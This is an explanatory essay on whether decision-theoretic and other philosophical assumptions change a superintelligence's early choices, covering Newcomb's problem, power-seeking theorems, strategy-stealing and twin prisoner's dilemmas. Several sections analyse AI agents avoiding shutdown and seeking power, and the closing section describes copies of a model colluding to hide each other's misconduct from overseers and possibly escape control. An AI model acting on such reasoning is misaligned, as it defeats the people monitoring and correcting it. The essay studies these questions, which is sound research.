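# Whether Different Philosophical Assumptions Change What a Superintelligence Does Early On

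## What it means for a philosophical assumption to change an early action

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts in practically every field, including science, strategy and persuasion. Two such systems could have the same evidence, skill and goal, and still reason from different philosophical assumptions. They might disagree, for example, about what makes a choice rational or what an agent can infer from its own existence. Some people who think about advanced AI expect such disagreements to affect a superintelligence's first important choices, while others expect them to affect only later choices, or none. Who is right affects which philosophical questions the builders of these systems can safely leave for later.

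A philosophical prior is a starting assumption that evidence does not clearly settle. One kind is a decision theory, a rule for turning beliefs and values into a choice. Suppose an agent and its exact copy must each decide, without contact, whether to share a resource or grab it. Under one decision theory, the agent should treat its own choice as a sign of what the copy will do, while under another it should ignore the resemblance because its choice cannot affect the copy's.

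An anthropic assumption is a rule for drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists and observes what one does. In one example, engineers toss a fair coin and start one copy of an agent if it lands heads, or a hundred identical copies if it lands tails. A copy that knows the setup but not the result might leave the probability of heads at 1/2. It might instead reason that tails would create a hundred times as many copies that it could be, and put heads at 1/101. Ways of valuing outcomes are priors too. An agent choosing between the energy of one star for certain and an even chance at the energy of three takes the gamble if it values each star equally, but takes the certain star if a second star adds little value for it. Better data about coins or stars would not determine which rule an agent should use.

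### Two readings of expected utility

Most work on rational choice assumes that an agent should maximise expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on his chance of passing. If, for example, passing is worth 100, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 30% to 80%, then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying has one of 30.

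The calculation uses the probability of passing *if* the student studies, and that "if" can be read as causal or evidential. An act can be evidence for something it does not cause. For example, someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and sees heads has some evidence that the next toss will also be heads, even though the first toss does not affect the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells it to choose the act that would be the best news, given everything the act is evidence for. The student can follow either theory, since studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one.

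The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which is named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and guessed what it would choose. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

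| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates the value of each choice when the predictor is right with probability R whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent's utility is proportional to money. On EDT, taking one box is worth R × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, because the million is then there only if the predictor was wrong. At 90% accuracy, one box is worth $900,000 and both are worth $101,000. An EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

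CDT takes both boxes no matter how accurate the predictor is. If q is the probability that the million is already in the box, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

The figure of 50.05% depends on the prizes. The philosopher David Lewis showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the theories recommend different choices once the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. If the large prize is $10,000 instead of $1 million, the threshold rises to 55%. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that EDT recommends taking one box with any predictor better than blind guessing, provided the large prize is large enough.

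The agent must also believe that the predictor's record applies to its own case. Neal discusses a contestant who knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides anything. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT also recommends taking both.

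A choice between these theories counts as a philosophical prior, rather than a mistake that a clever enough agent would correct, because neither debate nor experiment has settled it. Neal, who argues that CDT is right, observes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents that follow EDT almost always leave as millionaires and agents that follow CDT almost never do. Defenders of CDT accept this, but reply that the situation happens to reward irrational people and that each of those millionaires passed up $1,000. Both camps predict the same winnings and disagree about what the winnings show, so running the experiment again would not help.

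Intuitions about everyday choices cannot decide between the two theories either, because in normal circumstances both recommend the same acts. Horwich (1985) concedes this in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, even though the paper rejects the causal theory, partly for being more complex and partly for building in what Horwich considers an arbitrary bias about time.

That concession is an instance of behavioural equivalence. Two priors are behaviourally equivalent over a stated set of decisions if they lead to the same choices in all of them. CDT and EDT are equivalent over exams, grocery shopping, and Newcomb problems with a predictor that is right 50.03% of the time. They are also equivalent if both boxes are transparent, since an agent that can see the money learns nothing about it from its own choice. They are not equivalent if the second box is opaque and the predictor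 is right 60% of the time, which is why the set has to be stated. An observer could therefore watch an agent make a million ordinary decisions without finding out which theory it follows. MacDermott and colleagues think AI systems may face the unusual cases far more often than people do, because other agents can copy or inspect their code.

### The switching point

Two agents with different priors may still act alike, and a simple test shows when this happens in many cases. Suppose an act lowers an agent's utility by c but raises it by V if some hypothesis H is true. An agent that gives H a probability of p expects a net gain of pV − c, so it should act when p exceeds c/V. That ratio is the switching point, the probability at which the agent's best action changes. However much two agents disagree about H, they will act alike as long as their probabilities are on the same side of the switching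 point.

Two agents can disagree widely about a philosophical assumption and still take the same early action. Suppose an agent needs the hardware on which thousands of older AI programs are running. It can delete the programs outright or first store copies of them, which uses 1 unit of resources. Let H be the hypothesis that programs of this kind have experiences that matter morally. If H is true, the copies are worth 1,000 units; if it is false, they are worth nothing. The switching point is therefore a probability of 0.1%, above which the agent should store the copies. An agent that gives H a probability of 2% expects a net gain of 19 units from storing them, and one that gives it 90% expects 899, so both store the programs.

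Now suppose that the benefit comes only from keeping the programs running, not from storing them, and that running them costs 500 units. The switching point rises to 50%. Two agents whose probabilities for H differ by only two percentage points can then act differently. An agent at 49% expects to lose 10 units by keeping the programs running and shuts them down, while an agent at 51% expects to gain 10 units and keeps them running.

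The agents themselves would consider this difference small, though. Each expects the other's choice to lose 10 units, on a question with 1,000 at stake. If the first pair of agents faced the same decision, the one at 2% would expect to lose 480 units by keeping the programs running and the one at 90% would expect to gain 400, so each would consider the other badly wrong. The size of the disagreement therefore depends on how far the two probabilities lie from the switching point, as well as whether they fall on opposite sides. Precautions that sacrifice little to guard against large losses have very low switching points, so agents with very different views will often both take them. Philosophical differences are more likely to affect whether agents take actions that sacrifice a lot.

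The example assumed that both agents put the same value on V and that the truth of H was independent of the act. Different kinds of priors change different parts of the calculation. A prior about what exists, or about the agent's own location, changes p. A way of valuing outcomes changes the switching point. If the stored programs would be worth only 10 units to an agent, its switching point is 10%, and it no longer stores them at a probability of 2%.

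An agent's decision theory affects which probability it compares with the switching point. In Newcomb's problem, leaving the transparent box behind gives up a certain $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000, so the switching point is 0.1%. An agent that follows EDT compares this with how much likelier the million is if it takes one box than if it takes both. For a predictor of accuracy R, that difference is R − (1 − R), or 2R − 1, which exceeds 0.1% exactly when R exceeds 50.05%. An agent that follows CDT compares the switching point with how much its choice *makes* the million likelier, which is zero however accurate the predictor is.

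### How soon, and whether it can be undone

Even when a philosophical assumption changes an action, the change may come too late to be urgent, or may be easy to reverse. For each case, we therefore also ask when the change would happen and how hard it would be to undo.

An early action is a choice that an agent makes before it has secured its position or had time to reflect at length. Elapsed time is only a rough guide, since a fast system could do a great deal of reflection in a week, while a threatened one could go years without being free to reflect. Answering a rival's first ultimatum would be an early action, but deciding how to use a distant galaxy, with no competitor left and a long time to think, would not.

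The other concerns whether the agent can undo the action. An agent that shuts down the old programs but stores them can restart them if it changes its mind about H, losing only the time in between, but an agent that deletes them without keeping a copy can't. Making binding promises or using up irreplaceable resources can also rule out later choices.

Sceptics doubt that philosophical priors will make much difference early on. They start from instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formulation of this thesis. On the sceptics' view, an agent can do a lot to stay in existence, gather resources and keep its options open before it needs a theory of rational choice, and CDT and EDT will mostly agree on the decisions it meets along the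 way. Once it is secure, it can take as long as it likes over philosophy and correct its mistakes. Joe Carlsmith gives this view some support in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where he says that people often get philosophical questions wrong and still get by, and that civilisation has to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path.

Their opponents reply that an agent must make some choices before it is secure. The usual example is a *commitment race*, in which each party gains by binding itself before the other does. *The Commitment Races problem* describes the constant pressure this creates to commit before thinking longer. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) notes that parties must also make some deals before they have had time for serious reflection, because those deals benefit both sides only while neither knows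 how things will turn out. Carlsmith, too, thinks it plausible that AI systems with the wrong approach to decision theory could do catastrophic damage in conflicts and negotiations. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni questions whether the problem can be left to later, wiser systems. He warns that people may already have built bad commitments into the early ones, and that nobody can be confident decision theory has a right answer for the later ones to find.

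## Gathering resources and power under different final goals

Sceptics get their strongest support from research on agents with different final goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that nearly all advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis and listed five means that are useful for almost any goal: surviving, keeping one's current goals, reasoning better, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

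An agent with a modest goal can still have reason to use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as it has nothing better to do. An agent that cares only about its home planet could still use the matter of other stars to defend that planet. With mature technology, acquiring these resources would take little effort, because one self-copying probe could start the settlement of much of the observable universe.

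The sceptics start from Bostrom's claim that an agent that wants 32 paperclips starts in the same way as one that wants to fill the galaxy with them. If he is right, they infer, two agents that both want to fill the galaxy with paperclips and disagree only about Newcomb's problem should surely start in the same way too. This inference depends on whether agents with different goals do start in the same way, and on whether agents with different philosophical priors would then do so too.

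### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the claim about goals mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent lives in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. It moves between states by choosing actions, and each state gives it a reward that represents how desirable that state is to the agent. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions, meaning most ways of assigning rewards to states.

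For example, suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and cannot come back. The left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose B, C or D. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, to the four outcomes. A gets the highest value in 6 of them, and an outcome behind the right door gets it in the other 18, so going right is best for three-quarters of these possible goals. If A is shutdown and the right door leads to 999 alternatives instead of three, going right is best for 99.9% of goals.

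The theorems use "most" in the same sense, counting all the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards over the states. Roughly, if one action leads to a larger set of options than another, and that set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, then the first action is optimal for at least as many shufflings. Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable version for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. An agent that is shut down stays in a single state, while one that keeps running can settle in many, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads at once to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

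These proofs cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), later work extends the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn their own goals. But Turner has argued that trained systems do not in general optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* accepts this as a reason for caution about applying the theorems to them.

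The state with more power is not always the one most agents prefer, either. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by how well an agent can do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions. A state can have the higher average because it suits some agents very well, even though most would do better elsewhere.

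### Which positions give more power

Maximizing the sum of rewards over time is only one kind of goal an agent could have. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, allows for others. Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree to a final outcome. Some branches depend on its choices and others on chance events with fixed probabilities. The agent can value the outcomes in any way. Each plan it could follow gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. A position is more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

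To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution favours no outcome over another, gives every region of possible utility functions some chance, and gives no chance to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the position with less. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with more, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

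Tarsney tries out four definitions of "more power" and gets a different strength of convergence from some of them:

| Position P gives more power than position Q if | A random agent choosing between P and Q |
|---|---|
| P offers every lottery that Q offers, and others too | is more likely to choose P |
| P offers every lottery that Q offers, and also every slight variation on each | chooses P with probability 1 |
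| P would offer every lottery that Q offers, and others too, if we relabelled the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose P |
| P would offer every lottery that Q offers, and also every slight variation on each, if we relabelled the outcomes | is more likely to choose P |

The result in the second row is the strongest, and its proof is short. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it could improve on its favourite lottery in Q by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and P always lets it do so. Survival usually fits at least the definition in the first row. A destroyed agent is left with only the lottery that follows if it does nothing, and a surviving agent can get roughly the same lottery by choosing to do nothing. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

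Few real choices are this simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power could rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. The proof compares two positions, which can be illustrated with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can exclude one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent, which gives three outcomes a value of 1 and the fourth a value of 0, prefers the first position because it can exclude the bad outcome. A hard-to-please agent, which gives one outcome a value of 1 and the rest 0, prefers the second because it can make the good outcome more likely.

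| | Value of excluding one outcome | Value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-please agent | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard-to-please agent | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Under Tarsney's conditions, a draw could consist almost entirely of either easy-to-please or hard-to-please agents. Without knowing which, we cannot tell which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Suppose a new position lets the agent make any outcome it chooses 99% likely, with the other 1% spread evenly over the rest. The position is worth 0.99 to the hard-to-please agent, about twice its best alternative. It is worth 0.997 to the easy-to-please agent, which gives up almost nothing by taking it. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence would be more useful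 for predicting an agent with a good chance of overwhelming power. It might be of little use for predicting one agent among many in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent may want. The sceptics' argument is thus weaker for a superintelligence with several equal rivals than for one that can outclass everyone.

### Having power and pursuing it

An agent may find power useful and still have good reason not to pursue it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of someone who would find a billion dollars useful but does not try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. In the example of the two doors, suppose that the agent's values for the four outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and that going right reduces the value of the outcome by c. The probability that going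 right is still the better choice is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. This is 75% when c is 0 but only 50.1% when c is 0.25, at which point we could predict the agent's choice barely better than by tossing a coin.

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but lets the agent care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. In a one-off decision, such desires are as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. But over a series of decisions, Gallow finds some convergence. Random desires make an agent more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's cases, an agent sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes, the first is the agent's favourite one time in five, so the agent waits on the first day 80% of the time.

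However, a preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With at most three rounds, there are four plans: never play, or play once, twice or three times. Three of the four start with roulette, so if we think each plan is equally likely, we should expect the agent to risk its life in the first round 75% of the time.

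Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than this suggests. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, which it can often reach in several ways, while Gallow's may have desires about how it reaches them, including a dislike of seizing power. Tarsney accepts that such desires would rule out absolute convergence. But if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so Tarsney thinks agents might still choose power more often than not.

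Tarsney was also responding to the philosopher David Thorstad, whose *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) had criticised the theorems. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claims that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish the claim about disempowerment.

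One of Thorstad's objections is to how Turner counts states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's method implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would do so, designers could easily make them safe. If agents would instead see all sheep-counting as much the same, we cannot predict their behaviour from the number of states, so we cannot conclude that they will avoid shutdown just because it is a single state. A defender could reply that we should count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about, and that a running agent can bring about more of these than one that has shut down. That seems right, but it requires an assumption about what agents care about, and the theorems were supposed to work without one.

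Thorstad also objects that when we shuffle an agent's values, we learn about other possible agents rather than the original one. An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down, even if most agents with shuffled versions of its values would not.

Those who doubt that philosophical priors change a superintelligence's early behaviour can accept much of this. They need to show only that two superintelligences with different priors would make the same early choices, which might be to gather resources on a modest scale without disempowering anyone. But to show this they need to know what those two agents would do, and they can't infer that just from the fact that power would be useful or that most agents would seek it.

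### From different goals to different priors

The theorems vary an agent's goals and hold its beliefs and decision rule fixed. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and gives every chance event in the tree a set probability. The two superintelligences in the sceptics' argument share a goal but differ in their beliefs or their decision rule. Agreement among agents with different goals therefore does not establish agreement among agents with different priors.

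Sceptics could try to prove convergence separately for each prior. Gallow's results already cover both CDT and EDT, since they hold whether we read an act's expected utility causally or evidentially. But convergence across goals guarantees broad agreement between priors only when it is nearly complete. Suppose that agents with either of two priors go through the right door for 75% of goals. They may go left for different goals, so the two priors could lead to different choices for up to half of all goals. If agents with each prior go right for 99% of goals, the priors can disagree for at most 2%. On Tarsney's analysis, such near-complete convergence is most plausible when agents can easily gain near-absolute power.

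Agents with the same goal can make different choices about resources. In another of Gallow's cases, an agent that wants only paperclips faces a predictor that is never wrong. The predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it expected the agent to hand one back later. Before deciding whether to hand one back, the agent can pay 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. An EDT agent that decides afresh at each stage knows that if it heard the prediction, it would refuse to hand one back, and so would have received nothing. It therefore pays the 90, hands one back and ends up with 9. An EDT agent that chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it hands back one paperclip without paying the 90 and ends up with 99.

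Differences in belief matter most when seeking power is risky. Suppose that an agent's present position is worth 0.5, a more powerful position is worth 0.9, and a failed attempt to reach it is worth 0. If the attempt fails with probability p, it is worth 0.9 × (1 − p), so the agent should make it only if p is below about 44%. An agent that puts the risk at 30% values the attempt at 0.63 and goes ahead, while one that puts it at 60% values the attempt at 0.36 and stays where it is, even though both value the more powerful position equally. Different anthropic assumptions could lead to these different estimates if they affected how likely each agent thought it was to be in a test that punishes attempts to gain power. Diminishing returns to resources would instead change the highest risk an agent would accept. If the more powerful position were worth only 0.6, that limit would fall to about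 17%.

Bostrom noticed several exceptions of this kind in 2012. An EDT agent might adopt altruistic goals towards similar agents elsewhere in the universe, because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same. An agent that thinks it may be living in a simulation could have reasons that depend on what kind of simulation it expects. The possible existence of rival superintelligences also complicates an agent's reasons, in ways that Bostrom thought nobody yet fully understood.

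### Copying a rival's strategy

Sceptics can use a different argument for a world with rivals. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that an AI with goals unlike ours controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that humans could divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves humans with 99% of the total. The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI uses, a group of humans with similar resources has one that gains as much *flexible* influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption.

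A superintelligence that has not settled its philosophical views can take the place of the humans in this argument. If the assumption holds, the agent loses nothing by leaving those views unsettled, because it can gain influence by copying its more opinionated rivals, keep its share, and decide later how to use it.

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Several depend on human weaknesses, such as our need for a habitable planet, and might not matter between two superintelligences, but others would. A group with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, and a majority that wants the world to survive could not copy that threat. Agents that care less about disaster can also use risky technologies and make dangerous commitments that cautious agents must avoid. Agents with simple, explicit goals may form coalitions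 more easily. And if an agent with 1% of the resources devotes all of them to long-term influence while everyone else devotes a tenth of theirs, its share of that influence rises to about 9%. Christiano also mentions that influencing simulations could matter, but sees no obvious way this would break the assumption. A majority that can't copy a minority's harmful strategy may still be able to stop it. Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to be a useful default.

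Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with emphasising two of the eleven failures, is more critical. Taylor's symmetry argument applies to games with a fixed total payoff, where one side can gain only what the other loses. Some who find the assumption useful reply that competition for the resources of space comes close to this. Wei Dai offers a simple counterexample. Two players each own half of a galaxy and can spend some of it competing for a second galaxy, which is divided in proportion to what each spends. Each player's best response to the other is to spend a quarter of a galaxy. Each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy, but could have had a whole one if they had split the second galaxy evenly without competing. The reply is that fast probes that take few resources to build and launch might claim nearly everything within reach, so spending more would gain a player very little.

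In that contest both players lose equally. Wei Dai's button game shows how one player can be at a disadvantage even though both have the same options. At most one of them can win, and they value the possible results as follows:

| | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender, which lets B win. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both players lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

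A's best move depends on what B would do. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B would press. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A does best to surrender, even though its button is as good as B's. If A could rely on B to pass, passing would be worth 2.5 to A. A is at a disadvantage because it would be fairly content with a victory for B, so it has more to lose from a disaster than B does.

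A's choice depends on how much it values B's victory. Below a value of 1.8, A presses the button, so lowering the value from 2 to 1.7 would make it accept a 40% chance that both players lose. That value might depend on a philosophical question, such as whether the beings B would create have lives that matter morally. If so, two versions of A with the same evidence and skill could answer the question differently and make opposite, irreversible choices on the first move.

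## Decisions involving predictors and copies of the agent

A superintelligence may have rivals that can predict what it will do, and some of the agents it deals with may be copies of it. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) can recommend different acts in both situations, but they agree on most other decisions.

### When the two theories agree

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) shows that CDT and EDT differ in only one probability. Let *s* be a fact that the agent does not know and cannot affect, such as the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. To evaluate an act *a*, CDT uses P(*s*), the probability of that fact, while EDT uses P(*s* | *a*), its probability given that the agent performs the act. If the act is no evidence about any such fact, the two probabilities are equal and the theories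 must agree.

Most decisions are like this. An agent choosing between two sites for a solar farm does not know how cloudy each will be. Its choice gives it no evidence about the weather, so both theories recommend the same site.

Everitt and colleagues nevertheless think that problems with Newcomb's structure are fairly common. For example, employers predict whether their staff will be honest, and often do better than chance. Suppose an employee could steal $100 from a manager who has already decided, by predicting her honesty, whether to give her a $10,000 bonus. Under EDT, she should not steal if her honesty is evidence that raises the probability of the bonus by more than one percentage point. That evidence doesn't count under CDT, but she should not steal under CDT either if stealing also carries more than a 1% risk of a $10,000 fine. People usually have causal reasons like this one alongside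 the evidential ones, so the theories often agree even when someone is making predictions. An AI system's predictors could be far more accurate, because they may have its source code.

### The tickle defence

Some philosophers have argued that the theories agree even more widely, because an agent that knows its own motives learns little from its own choices. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts ill and also makes them fond of cats. An agent that may have the parasite must decide whether to stroke a kitten. Suppose stroking the kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. A third of those who stroke kittens have the parasite, compared with a twelfth of those who do not. On a simple reading of EDT, stroking the kitten is worth 1 − 10/3, or about −2.3, and leaving it alone is worth −10/12, or about −0.8. The agent therefore leaves the kitten alone, even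 though doing so would not cure an infection.

The *tickle defence* is a reply on behalf of EDT. The parasite works by making the agent want to stroke the kitten, and the agent can notice this desire, the "tickle". The desire already gives the agent all the evidence its act could provide. If half of all agents with this desire have the parasite, the agent expects to lose 5 whether or not it strokes the kitten, and stroking it adds 1. EDT therefore agrees with CDT that the agent should stroke the kitten.

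*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) examines how far this reply extends. The philosopher Ellery Eells assumed that a rational agent's choice is influenced only through its beliefs and desires. If so, an agent that knows its beliefs and desires gets no further evidence about a prediction from its choice. An agent using EDT would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as an agent using CDT does.

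Another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, objected that the agent might never finish deliberating. If it starts out undecided, taking one box would be much better evidence of the million than taking both, so the agent leans towards one box. As it becomes surer of its choice, actually making that choice provides less evidence. Eventually, taking one box makes the million only 0.1 percentage points likelier, which is worth $1,000, exactly what the agent would give up by leaving the other box. The two options now look equally good, so the agent stops there, almost certain that it will take one box, a choice CDT never permits.

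Huttegger replies that an agent should not stop thinking just because two options are tied. It can continue to learn about its own motives, which weakens the evidence further and breaks the tie in favor of taking both boxes. In Huttegger's model, deliberation leads the agent to take both boxes from almost any starting point.

But the model assumes that the agent can learn everything relevant about how it decides. Lewis pointed out that real agents may lack such self-knowledge, and Huttegger accepts that the defence can fail if the agent thinks the predictor understands the agent's decision-making better than the agent does. If the predictor is a human psychologist, a superintelligence might know its own motives well enough to learn nothing from its choices. Such self-knowledge would help less against a rival that can run the superintelligence's code, because the rival could see the conclusion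 of reasoning that the superintelligence has only begun.

### Changing itself before the prediction

An agent that follows CDT may also have causal reasons to turn itself into an agent that takes one box. Suppose that a predictor with 90% accuracy will examine the agent tomorrow and offer it the two boxes next week. If the agent stays as it is, it will take both boxes and can expect $101,000. If it rewrites its code today to take only one, it can expect $900,000. The predictor will examine the new code, so the rewrite causes the gain of $799,000, and CDT recommends it. If the predictor had examined the agent yesterday, however, the rewrite could not affect the prediction and would cost the agent $1,000.

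Researchers call the agent that results from such a rewrite "son-of-CDT". It takes one box if the predictor examined it after the rewrite and both boxes if the predictor examined it before. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time. A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors does not keep its decision theory, because CDT itself recommends changing it.

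The rewrite would happen early. Others may form new predictions every day, so the agent should make the change as soon as it expects predictors to matter. It must also make the change hard to undo, or it would go back to taking both boxes once the predictor had finished examining it. An agent that already follows EDT can take one box without binding itself, provided the tickle defence does not apply.

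After rewriting itself, the agent still disagrees with EDT about predictions that others made from older information, such as records of its training. That disagreement should fade as those predictions go out of date. The agent also disagrees with EDT about agents that resemble it but that it cannot influence, and this disagreement may persist. For example, an AI company can start thousands of copies of a system from one file. Once they are running, a copy that rewrites itself does not change the others, so under CDT it has no reason to start cooperating with them. Copies that follow CDT can still cooperate if they can make enforceable agreements or expect to meet again.

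### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its copy must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The agent receives the following points:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | +1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | +2 | 0 |

The agent gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the copy does. An agent that follows CDT will therefore defect, even if it is certain that the copy will make the same choice. Two copies that follow CDT get nothing, although they would get one point each if they both cooperated.

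For EDT, the answer depends on the probability *m* that the two choices match. Cooperating is worth *m* − (1 − *m*), or 2*m* − 1. Defecting is worth 2 × (1 − *m*), or 2 − 2*m*. Cooperating is therefore better if *m* is above 75%. At 90%, it is worth 0.8 and defecting is worth 0.2, while at 60% these values are reversed. The threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because an agent that cooperates gives up one point for the chance of only two more. An EDT agent would cooperate with a close copy but defect, like a CDT agent, against an agent that only loosely resembles it.

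The tickle defence also matters for copies that choose partly at random. If two copies run the same code on the same input with no randomness, they must make the same choice, however well each knows its own motives. But language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose that each copy cooperates with a probability of 90% and that their random draws are independent. An EDT agent that knows this learns nothing about the copy from its own choice, so it defects. Now suppose that the agent is unsure about its own tendencies, and thinks the shared probability is equally likely to be 95% or 5%. It should then expect the copy to cooperate with a probability of 90.5% if it cooperates itself, but only 9.5% if it defects, so it cooperates. Two EDT agents could therefore treat their copies differently just because one knows its own tendencies better.

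Software agents may meet copies of themselves from their first day of use. Two copies might compete for computing time, or work for rival businesses that must decide whether to cut prices. Some proposals for keeping AI systems safe also rely on the systems policing one another. MacDermott and colleagues warn that powerful agents could use some decision theories to collude against the people overseeing them. Suppose each of two copies can report the other's misconduct, with the payoffs in the table and reporting as defection. Two CDT agents would report each other, while two EDT agents that expected to make the same choice would stay silent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 raises the same concern about using models that favour EDT to monitor themselves, but adds that other agents might find such models easier to cooperate with. If the misconduct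 let the copies escape human control, a difference in decision theory would have had an early and irreversible effect.

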